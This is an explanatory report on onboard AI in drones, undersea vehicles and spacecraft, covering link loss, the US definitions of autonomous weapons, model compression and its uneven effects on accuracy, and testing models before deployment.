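# Running AI models on board drones and other autonomous platforms: testing, updating, auditing and human control

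## What onboard AI is and why platforms lose their links

Onboard AI, or edge AI, means running a machine-learning model on a vehicle's own computer instead of on a remote server. A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted on examples until the model gives useful outputs for new inputs, such as the label "truck" for part of a camera image. Engineers call each run on new input an inference. The vehicle, or platform, may be an aircraft, a boat, an undersea vehicle, a ground robot or a spacecraft. A drone over a battlefield or a survey vehicle under sea ice often has no dependable data connection, or link, so its designers put a model on board, usually one much smaller than the data-centre models most people use over the internet.

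According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and hitting a single target with one small drone typically takes three to six people. Nearly all of them work through the link to the drone.

### Three arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, a remote pilot watches video from the platform and sends back steering commands over a link that must run continuously and with little delay. CSIS calls this link a tether because operators use it to fly, navigate, identify the target and fire. When the link breaks, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

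A second arrangement sends sensor data to a model somewhere else. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management software, applies AI analysis to live drone video. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar commercial product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ships' tracking signals so that vision models can find and follow vehicles or spot changes in terrain. The server can be as large as its owner wants, and staff can replace the model or store every output without touching the platform. If the link breaks, the analysis stops. An aircraft with an ordinary autopilot may keep flying and filming, but the new video can't be analysed until the aircraft lands or reconnects.

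When the model runs on the platform, camera frames travel a few centimetres by cable to a computer that has to fit the platform's power and weight limits. The link carries orders to the platform and short reports back, such as a position, a cropped image or the coordinates of a detected vehicle. If the link fails, the platform keeps recognising objects and steering, but people can no longer see what the model has detected, correct a wrong label or call the platform back.

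A single flight often combines these arrangements. Valle reported in the Norwegian technical press (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, 2026) that human pilots still fly drones in Ukraine most of the way, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part. This stretch is commonly about 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

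### Why links fail

A drone's radio link is weakest on the final approach, mostly because of the drone's distance from the pilot and the jammer. A receiver has to pick its own signal out of background noise, and a jammer transmits more noise on the same frequencies. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a drone ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power receives the noise 400 times as strongly as the commands. Directional antennas and changes of frequency help, but the drone is still flying towards the jammer and away from the pilot.

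Terrain and distance can also break the link. The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range even over flat ground. With an antenna at head height, the limit is about 40 kilometres for a drone 100 metres up and about 16 kilometres for one at ten metres. Hills and buildings can block the signal at much shorter distances. A drone that dives on a target can therefore lose contact with its pilot even when there is no enemy transmitter nearby.

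A drone may lose satellite navigation while still linked to its pilot, or the other way round. Navigation signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive so faint that a modest transmitter can drown them out. On the Ukrainian front a drone can easily lose both navigation and its control link, since Russian forces jam both, as experts and manufacturers told the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*.

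Undersea vehicles have never had a good communications link. Salt water absorbs radio so strongly that a Wi-Fi signal fades out within centimetres. Very low frequencies reach submarines some tens of metres down, but they carry only a few hundred bits a second and need enormous transmitting antennas on land. Sound travels much further, and an acoustic modem can send some thousands of bits a second over a few kilometres, but even compressed video needs about a million. Sound is also slow. It travels through water at 1,500 metres a second, so a question and its answer across ten kilometres take more than 13 seconds, which is too long for anyone to steer the vehicle remotely. Operators therefore plan the mission beforehand, the vehicle carries it out, and they read its data when it surfaces.

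Spacecraft have gaps in contact because of their orbits and distance from Earth. A satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station in about ten minutes and may not return for an hour and a half or longer, though relay satellites can shorten the gap. A signal to Mars takes between three and 22 minutes each way, and for about two weeks every two years the Sun is between the two planets. NASA's Curiosity rover therefore carries software that finds rocks in its camera images and aims a laser instrument at some of them. Scientists specify in advance the kind of rock they want, and the software picks the individual rock.

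Engineers had dealt with the absence of an operator for decades before anyone jammed a quadcopter, but the comparison between spacecraft and drones is limited. If Curiosity picks an uninteresting rock, the scientists lose a measurement. A spacecraft with a fault can usually turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions, which an aircraft with ten minutes of battery cannot do.

### Four functions under one name

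Newspapers and manufacturers use "AI drone" for machines that do quite different things.

Some of them only navigate. Without satellite signals, a platform can estimate its position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, but small errors accumulate, and after a long flight the estimate may be far off. Software can correct this drift by matching the camera's view of the ground to a stored map. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that the company uses this method for the final course correction and that a human should still make the final decision. This kind of navigation involves no judgement about what to attack, but it can still do harm. Another UNN interviewee warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

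Object recognition labels objects in an image, usually with a box around each one and a confidence score. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told the agency that the system compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand. That describes the result fairly well, but a neural network does not store the example images. Training adjusts its numerical parameters to capture what the examples have in common. Hetman added that the system does not understand the situation as an operator does. For example, it can identify a truck without understanding why the truck is there.

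Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last part of its flight towards a target that someone has already selected. The pilot marks a patch of the image, tracking software follows that patch from frame to frame, and the autopilot turns the drone to keep it centred. The software does not need to identify what the patch shows.

Target selection means choosing which object the weapon will attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US military, defines it as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A system that recognises objects can easily become one that selects targets. If a drone recognises five trucks and then attacks one without a person choosing which, it has selected a target. A drone that only reports the trucks may use the same neural network, and the difference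 may be only a few lines of ordinary code and the unit's orders.

Even specialists blur the two. One expert UNN interviewed speaks of AI for "target selection" in long-range strikes and describes a drone that carries images of tanks and transport vehicles and looks for them independently. The same article also contains the opposite assessment, that AI cannot yet choose which vehicle to hunt and can only head for whatever best matches an image in its memory. Both descriptions could fit the same drone. The phrase "last mile" autonomy is similarly ambiguous. Wood and colleagues find it applied both to weapons that make the final selection within limits their operators have set and to weapons that act by themselves only as a fail-safe, when jamming has cut off the operator.

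### Who selects the target

US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Within that restriction, it may by itself find and track potential targets, point them out, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore run navigation, recognition and terminal guidance on board.

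The classification depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. A person who orders an attack on a particular column on the road has chosen the target. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model within an area, the machine makes that choice, so the drone with a stored library of vehicle types would count as autonomous if its crew launched it with only that instruction.

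Neither definition mentions where the computer is, and older weapons show that its location matters little. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon, and it predates the neural networks now in use by two decades. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on after launch and need no link once they have left the launcher, but the directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target in front of it.

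| | A person selects the target | The machine selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer on the platform** | A drone homes in on a vehicle that its pilot has marked | Harpy attacks a radar that it has found by itself |
| **Computer elsewhere** | Software flags vehicles in streamed video and a commander picks one | Command software assigns targets to drones with no one approving them, which CSIS expects soon |

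The lower right-hand case worries CSIS most. The think tank wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets, including software that commands other machines from a distance, whereas officials still picture something that flies.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior US officials before formal development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones follow the ordinary process. An inspector could not always tell from the hardware which process applies. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must still approve each attack. The unit's rules and the weapon's settings make it semi-autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators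 chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and identify aircraft after losing the signal.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. According to Just Security, the directive does not specify whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one as members of the original group. The record of actual use is also disputed. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces without any data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer rejects that reading. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS maintains that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end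 autonomy on a platform, though it says the V2U comes closest. Part of that disagreement is about what counts as autonomy. CSIS means a machine that takes a goal and works out the route, the search and the method of attack, while the US definition requires only that the machine can select and engage targets, which a fairly crude weapon can do.

One class of weapon in the directive, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, does depend on the link. It selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Department of Defense rightly treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon, because a distant supervisor can stop it only while the connection lasts. Jamming the link leaves the weapon unsupervised. A semi-autonomous drone whose pilot picked the target before the signal was lost stays in the same category, although the pilot can no longer change the decision.

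These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Two months earlier the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to describe future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

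The memorandum also requires that military AI be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. On a remotely piloted drone, people could do both over the link. A pilot could see from the video that a truck was an ambulance, a commander could call off the attack, and an engineer could notice that the model was mislabelling tractors. A recorder on the ground kept the video even if the drone never came back. Without the link, each of these jobs has to be done through testing before launch, by other software on the platform, or by examining whatever data survives, or it isn't done at all. What can replace the link, and how much of the control it gave people can they keep?

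## Fitting a model onto a small platform

A platform that has lost its link can use only the computer it carries. On a small drone, this is often a module smaller than a bank card, powered by the same battery as the propellers. The module's memory and speed determine which models can run on board, and engineers usually have to shrink a model before it fits. Shrinking a model changes some of its answers, and these changes may not show up in its average score.

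### From camera frame to steering command

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish AI company Scaleout, gives an unusually detailed public account of an onboard system. Scaleout built software that lets a drone find, rank and pursue vehicles with no operator, and tested it at Karlskoga at minus 18 degrees Celsius. Most other systems process a camera frame in much the same steps.

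Software usually shrinks each camera frame before the model processes it, often to about 640 pixels across, and this loses detail. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, a six-metre truck 500 metres away spans about 20 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, but fewer than seven when the frame is shrunk to 640.

The detector, a neural network, then returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and ordinary code discards the boxes that score below a threshold. A high threshold discards vehicles that are blurred or half hidden, while a low one keeps rocks and sheds wrongly detected as vehicles. The detector can only assign classes its makers gave it. Scaleout lists three target types: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. A detector with only those three classes would either miss an ambulance or label it as one of the three. Scaleout also reports that heavy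 fog and low-contrast snow were difficult for its models.

Tracking software has to work out whether a box in this frame shows the same truck as a box in the last one, usually by comparing position, movement and appearance. When two similar trucks pass each other, the tracker can swap them, and the drone then follows a truck its pilot didn't choose. Targets also disappear behind trees, or leave the picture when the drone turns sharply. Scaleout's drone then flies towards the last known position and searches until a new detection passes a confidence threshold. If another truck of the same type has since parked there, the software could easily mistake it for the original.

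A box around an object in an image gives the object's direction but not its distance. Without a depth sensor, software can estimate the distance by multiplying the object's known length by the lens's focal length in pixels, then dividing by the object's length in the image, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a six-metre truck that spans 30 pixels is 200 metres away. If the box is three pixels too long, the estimate drops to about 182 metres. A wrong label causes a larger error. If the vehicle is really nine metres long, it is 300 metres away.

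Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent for single frames, and of one to two metres after the software averages many frames, giving more weight to confident detections. Averaging removes jitter but not errors that stay the same from frame to frame, such as a wrong vehicle length or a wrong position for the drone. Scaleout's account opens with a drone flying without GPS but later lists GPS drift as a source of error, so the drone presumably used satellite positions at least some of the time. If so, jamming satellite navigation would make the estimated positions of both the drone and the target less accurate.

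When several vehicles are in view, the software scores each one with a weighted formula and steers the drone towards the one with the highest score. People choose the criteria before the flight, but the software applies them to vehicles that nobody has looked at, and the ranking can change during the flight if a higher-scoring vehicle appears. One false detection of a high-priority vehicle could therefore draw the drone away from a real target or towards something that isn't a target.

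Finally, control software turns the target's position into small steering corrections and sends them, 30 to 50 times a second, to the flight controller, a separate computer that keeps the aircraft stable. Errors from earlier steps now affect how the drone flies: a jittering box makes it weave, and an outdated position makes it overshoot. But a wrong label may have no visible effect on the flight, because the flight controller receives only steering corrections and steers just as smoothly towards the wrong truck.

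### Time, memory and power

Scaleout aims for an inference time of 30 milliseconds or less on a drone flying at about 20 metres a second, which covers 0.6 metres in that time. If the drone had to send each frame to a remote computer and wait an assumed one second for the answer, it would cover 20 metres. Some connections are much faster. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts cloud inference at 200 to 300 milliseconds over a constrained connection, or four to six metres of flight. That delay is acceptable for a drone reporting a parked truck, but not for one steering the last few metres towards a moving truck. The camera, the tracker and the aircraft's own response add to the inference time.

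Multiplying a model's number of parameters by the bits used for each, then dividing by eight, gives an estimate of the memory it needs in bytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. YOLOv8 nano, the detector on Scaleout's drone, takes up about 10.7 megabytes according to its maker, Ultralytics, or roughly 1/3,300 of what the 4-bit language model needs. A detector with three million parameters at 8 bits would need about three megabytes.

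Much of this work runs on Nvidia's Jetson modules. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the research institute GovAI, describes them as the most widely fielded chips for onboard AI and adds that US adversaries in China and Russia also use them. The table lists the current Orin family. The figures for the Orin Nano and AGX Orin come from *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026), and those for the Orin NX come from *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026).

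| Module | Memory | Power settings | Parameters that would fill the memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 7–15 W | 16 billion |
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 10–40 W | 32 billion |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 128 billion |

Nvidia also sells versions of the two larger modules with half as much memory, and it has since added a 25-watt setting to the Orin Nano. The last column gives upper limits that no real system reaches, because the operating system, the camera images and the model's intermediate results also take up memory.

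By this arithmetic a 70-billion-parameter model fits on an AGX Orin, but it would run very slowly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it normally has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. The AGX Orin can read about 205 gigabytes a second, so this 35-gigabyte model can produce at most about six tokens a second. A 50-token answer would take more than eight seconds, and the drone would fly about 170 metres in that time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also considers processing speed the main constraint on onboard AI, ahead of memory, because chips built for onboard use perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations than those in data centres.

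Power limits the choice further. Onboard electronics get only about 5 to 15 percent of a drone's total power, according to *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026). On a drone that draws 200 watts in flight, that is 10 to 30 watts, enough for an Orin Nano but at most half of what an AGX Orin uses at its highest setting. A more powerful computer also adds weight. Running one at 60 watts for half an hour takes 30 watt-hours, or about 150 grams of lithium battery, and the drone needs more power to lift that battery and the larger heat sink.

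A lower power setting doesn't necessarily save energy. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an Orin Nano to run software that finds and measures greenhouse cucumbers. The board used 73 percent more energy per cucumber at its 7-watt setting than at 15 watts, presumably because it took much longer to process each one. A Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer, drew 47 percent less power than the Orin Nano but used two and a half times as much energy per cucumber, even though it ran a lighter program for outlining the fruit.

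A small detector runs comfortably within these limits. In the traffic-monitoring tests, the smallest version of the YOLO11 detector processed 43.7 frames a second on an Orin NX limited to 10 watts. The medium version at 40 watts used about six times as much energy per frame, assuming the board always draws the full power its setting allows. Detectors designed for small objects in aerial images take longer to run. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) presents one that ran at 24.3 frames a second on an Orin Nano, drawing 11.4 watts. A faster detector, YOLOv5n, reached 41.5 frames a second but scored 4.4 points lower on accuracy. The usual minimum for real-time flight below 30 kilometres an hour is 20 frames a second, but Scaleout's drone flew at more than 60 kilometres an hour. Designers who choose the faster detector give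 up some ability to spot distant or small objects, which may include people.

### The strike demonstration of January 2026

In January 2026, at a demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish unit of the British arms manufacturer, a drone running Scaleout's software located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and bombed it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the aircraft as a low-cost loitering munition, which flies around an area until it finds something to attack. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. Someone pressed a button to start the system, and after that manual input was optional.

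People had made several of the important decisions beforehand. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that they had set the mission's parameters, which led the drone to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and had drawn the map it relied on.

The model and hardware used in the January flight are harder to establish. Scaleout's February account names YOLOv8 nano, a Jetson Orin Nano and an airframe called the Airolit S1, and gives an inference time of about 30 milliseconds throughout. Tom's Hardware treats that account as describing a separate test. The two descriptions have a lot in common, including the winter setting, the ranking of targets and the strike, but some of Scaleout's technical details may not apply to the January flight.

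Scaleout's web page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the January demonstration as full autonomy without continuous radio links. According to Amir, however, a pilot stood by throughout and the connection never dropped. Amir also notes that BAE's press release does not mention the strike. The demonstration is decent evidence that a small onboard computer can do all the processing for such a mission, but one successful attack is not enough to estimate an error rate. It is much weaker evidence about how the drone would behave under jamming, because nobody jammed it, and jamming might also have disrupted its satellite navigation. Scaleout did cut a connection in a later trial with the Swedish Air Force, but it was the connection to a computer in a laboratory.

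The drone would probably count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the US definitions, because it chose among the vehicles itself while a pilot could still step in.

### Small detectors and general-purpose models

A detector can find trucks, but it can't follow an instruction to search a farm for trucks and stay away if a family seems to be living there. To do that, a drone would need something closer to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that also accepts images. GovAI found that neither kind of model yet matches a human drone operator. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions a real battlefield demands. Large general-purpose models can weigh context, but they haven't been shown to do so reliably when conditions change, and they are too slow for many tasks that need a quick response.

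In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions and measured how slowly they ran. In one question, a drone on a search-and-rescue flight near an airport has a rising crosswind, poor satellite positioning and 30 percent of its battery left, and the model has to pick the best of seven actions. One model with 2.6 billion parameters answered in about half a second on a Mac but took 6.3 seconds on a Qualcomm robotics board. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel about 126 metres in that time.

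Six seconds may be acceptable for a decision such as whether to return to base, especially if a separate flight controller keeps the aircraft stable in the meantime. Converting the models was often a bigger obstacle than the delay. Michelson and colleagues also tried four models designed to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best scored 77.65 percent on the Mac, higher than any text-writing model they tested, but only one of the four answered questions on the board.

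Some developers split the work between a large planning model and smaller models on the vehicles. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration by the US start-up Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned an attack on an empty truck. It then delegated the work to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes five gigabytes, which would fit on an Orin Nano with little to spare, while the planner would take at least 50. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment.

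If the larger model runs on a ground computer, the drone again depends on a communications link. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) reports that researchers often use this setup for drones that follow spoken or written directions, because the models need more power and payload capacity than the aircraft has. GovAI expects militaries to mix the arrangements, running the most capable models on external computers and a few large, expensive platforms, and more limited ones on cheap, mass-produced drones.

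GovAI also estimates that it will take at least one to three years before systems as capable as today's best models fit on most drones, assuming that current hardware constraints and trends in model efficiency continue. The estimate covers only when the models would physically fit. A model that fits may still be too slow, or may do well on general benchmarks but poorly at flying missions, and a company would have to be willing to supply it.

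### How engineers shrink a model

Engineers have three main ways to make a model smaller, and they often combine them. One is quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits than the 32 or 16 it usually has after training. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow only 16, so software has to round each parameter to the nearest available value.

Rounding a model's parameters can change what it detects. Suppose a toy detector has three parameters, 0.84, −0.31 and 0.05. It multiplies each by a measurement taken from an image, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above 0.10. If quantisation allows only multiples of 0.12, the parameters become 0.84, −0.36 and 0. For an image with the measurements 1, 0.5 and 1, the total falls from 0.735 to 0.66, and the detector still reports a vehicle. For an image with the measurements 0.5, 1 and 2, the total falls from 0.21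 to 0.06, and the detector no longer reports one.

If most images in a test set are clear-cut, like the first one, the average score will hardly change. The rounding also set the smallest parameter to zero. If that parameter responded to a feature of an unusual vehicle, the errors will concentrate on that vehicle.

When Kaur and colleagues compressed their detector with standard 8-bit quantisation, it ran 2.4 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi but found nothing in any image. The detector puts the pixel coordinates of each box and its confidence score into a single table of numbers, and the quantisation rounds every number in the table to a multiple of the same step size. Because coordinates run into the hundreds, the step was 7.71. Rounding changes a coordinate of 400 to about 401, which does no harm, but it changes a confidence of 0.85 to zero. They proved that no choice of calibration data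 could fix this. Keeping the last part of the network at full precision did fix it, but lost most of the speed gain. The average error in cucumber length was then 1.12 centimetres, compared with 0.82 for the uncompressed version.

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to the output, either singly or in groups. Removing single parameters leaves gaps that ordinary chips still process, so it often saves no time without special hardware, whereas removing groups leaves a smaller network that any chip can run faster. Pavel and colleagues cite results for image classifiers in which removing groups cut computation by 60 to 74 percent, made the models about two to three times as fast on edge hardware and lowered accuracy by about one percent. Detectors can also be pruned heavily. In *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025), a detector of road scenes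 lost 65 percent of its parameters and scored 0.6 points higher than before. On a more varied set of images, fewer parameters could be removed without losing accuracy.

Distillation trains a new, smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model learns from the large model's score for each class, for example 0.70 for truck, 0.25 for bus and 0.05 for car. These scores contain more information than the label "truck" alone. The small model can also learn the large model's mistakes.

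### What the average score hides

Reducing a detector's numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits usually makes it much faster with little loss of accuracy. Kaur and colleagues cut detection time on their Orin Nano from 120 to 46 milliseconds this way, while the average measuring error rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 centimetres, which may have been chance. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), the same change cut a fruit detector's processing time from about 12 milliseconds to six on a newer version of the board, and the detector kept nearly all of its accuracy.

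Going further, to 8 bits, is riskier. The fruit detector became no faster, lost considerably more accuracy and used only 12 to 14 percent less energy. Whether 8 bits make a model faster can depend on how engineers prepare it. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of giving Nvidia's software the same 8-bit settings on an AGX Orin, and only one of them shortened the run time.

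Some detectors perform almost as well at 8 bits. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that one model, which looks for damaged buildings in satellite images, lost only 0.31 points at 8 bits on a Jetson. A related model lost 3.24 points at 16 bits, before any 8-bit rounding. The researchers traced this loss to the one component that the other models lacked, which gave different results after they moved it to the Jetson. They attributed the difference to a porting bug that they had not yet fixed. The model still ran and produced boxes, so nothing in its normal operation would have alerted an operator.

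All these figures are averages, which can hide changes in how a compressed model handles particular images. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that heavily pruned image classifiers had about the same overall accuracy as the originals but diverged considerably on a narrow subset of images. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) gives part of the reason. When pruning shifts a model's parameters, the model's error rises more steeply for some groups of examples than for others. Retraining to account for this removed most of the disparity.

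Shrinking a model can make it worse at recognising rare classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) replaced a large classifier of plant diseases with a compact, quantised one. Overall accuracy fell only from 98.51 to 98.46 percent, but the average F1 score, which counts both missed and false labels, fell by 2.56 points for classes with fewer than 100 training images. Quantisation was probably not the main cause. When F1 was averaged equally across all classes, the smaller architecture lowered it by 0.60 points and quantisation by another 0.04. Results for single rare classes are unreliable, because one mistake in a class with four test images lowers the accuracy for that class by 25 percentage points.

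Quantising a ship detector meant to run on a satellite mostly caused it to miss ships. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) reports that average precision, a standard overall score for detectors, fell from 86 to 81 percent. The detector's remaining boxes were as reliable as before, but the share of ships it found dropped by about eight percentage points. It also put two boxes with different labels on the same vessel more often, and a few rare types of ship accounted for much of the loss in classification. If quantisation affected a drone's detector in the same way, its reports would look as trustworthy as before but omit more objects.

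Cutting the number of bits in a detection model may make it miss people sooner than most other objects. *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) found that it hurt the detection of people more than that of rigid, simple objects such as helmets. The detector lost more accuracy on objects with more complex shapes and textures, and people bend, crouch and wear varied clothes. This is a single set of experiments, but the results are a concern for drones that need to notice civilians standing beside a vehicle, because a test that scores only vehicles would not show this loss.

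Moving a model to a different computer can change its answers even with no further compression. Michelson and colleagues ran the same 4-bit file of one language model on the Mac and on the robotics board. It scored 69.3 percent on the Mac and 68.3 percent on the board, a difference small enough to be chance, but the answers differed on 224 of the 1,999 questions. Only the Mac was right on 79 of those, only the board was right on 59, and the two gave different wrong answers on the other 86. When the team repeated 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine, the same disagreements appeared every time. Small differences in how the two machines round intermediate results can add up to a different answer, although the team didn't trace the exact cause.

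These were language models, and a detector might be more or less stable. Still, a good score on a developer's desktop is weak evidence about any particular decision on the drone, so engineers have to test the compressed version on the board that will fly. The only model giving probabilities that ran on the board agreed with its Mac version on 97 of 100 questions, but the probability of an option differed by as much as 0.17. A rule to act only above a probability of 0.5 could therefore allow an action on one computer and block it on the other, even with the same file and input.

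## Testing a model before it is sent out

A drone without a link has no pilot to notice fog on the lens and adjust, so testers have to find out beforehand how its model handles unusual situations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that can vary, including cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, pedestrians, wildlife and enemy action, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Fifteen factors with five settings each make about 30 billion. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these and have to work out how far the results apply to the rest.

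### From stored images to field trials

Engineers usually start with cheap tests in which almost everything is simulated or recorded, then replace the artificial parts with real ones.

The test that takes the fewest resources uses held-out data, which are labelled images that developers set aside before training. They run the finished model on these images and compare its answers with the labels to check whether it has merely memorised its training examples. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting the images at random into training and test sets. With video, this can badly inflate the score, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Holding out whole flights, places or seasons gives a lower but more believable score.

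Stored images also can't show what happens after a mistake. If the model steers a drone towards the wrong truck, the recorded video does not change. In a simulation, the model's commands move a virtual vehicle, which changes its next input, so engineers can see how a small error grows into a swerve or a lost target. They can also test collisions and sensor failures without damaging equipment.

However, a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes how dogfighting software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The software received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors would have to estimate. Simulators for self-driving cars have become quite good because roads have lanes, signs and traffic rules. According to *AutonomyLens*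 (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), existing tools are much worse at representing the air and the sea, with their gusts, currents, patchy satellite navigation and unpredictable animals and people. The paper's example is a search drone that loses a missing person near dense foliage when a gust and poor satellite positioning coincide. A simulator that models each of these separately might never produce that failure.

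In the next stage, called processor-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the model on the actual processor while a separate computer continues to simulate the vehicle. This reveals commands that arrive too late, memory that runs out, and outputs that differ from those on the developer's desktop.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing then adds real components, such as the camera, the control board or the motors. This can expose the model to lens blur and flare, and to the delay before a motor responds. Part of the scene or the movement is still artificial, though. For example, a camera on a laboratory bench doesn't shake as it would on a flying drone.

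Field trials test the whole system outdoors, in real weather and, if the organisers arrange it, against jamming and people trying to fool it. They are slow and expensive. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter that flew within about a year of its 2012 contract but needed another six years of development and assessment before the Pentagon cleared it for operations. Smaller drones can get through the process faster, but they still need field trials. In July 2026 the US Army tested software that lets a small interceptor, the Bumblebee, find and ram other drones by itself. Operators and officials told Defense Daily that the software had improved but was not ready for production (*Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do*).

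### The version that will fly

Because compression or a different chip can change a model's answers, a test result applies only to the version tested. Accuracy can also drop much more in one part of a system than in another, so retesting only one part can miss the loss. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) presents a system that uses three models to spot people falling. Reducing the models from 32 to 8 bits barely changed the accuracy of the one that finds people in the picture, which went from 74.45 to 74.00 percent. The model that locates their joints dropped from 93 to about 84 percent, and the fall detector dropped from about 97 to 76 percent, which made it wrong roughly eight times as often.

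Settings chosen for the original model may not suit the compressed one. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* reports that, in tests of a satellite ship detector, the compressed (quantised) model gave lower confidence scores than the original to three quarters of the vessels that both found. A confidence threshold that worked well on the ground therefore discarded more real ships on board. Testers have to choose the threshold using the compressed model and measure how many extra false alarms a lower threshold lets through.

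*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, a paper on fruit detection, describes a testing procedure that drone makers could copy. The researchers built each version of the model on the machine that would run it, then measured its accuracy again in case the conversion had reduced it. Quantisation needs sample images to set its rounding steps, and the researchers took these only from the training set so that the test images stayed unseen.

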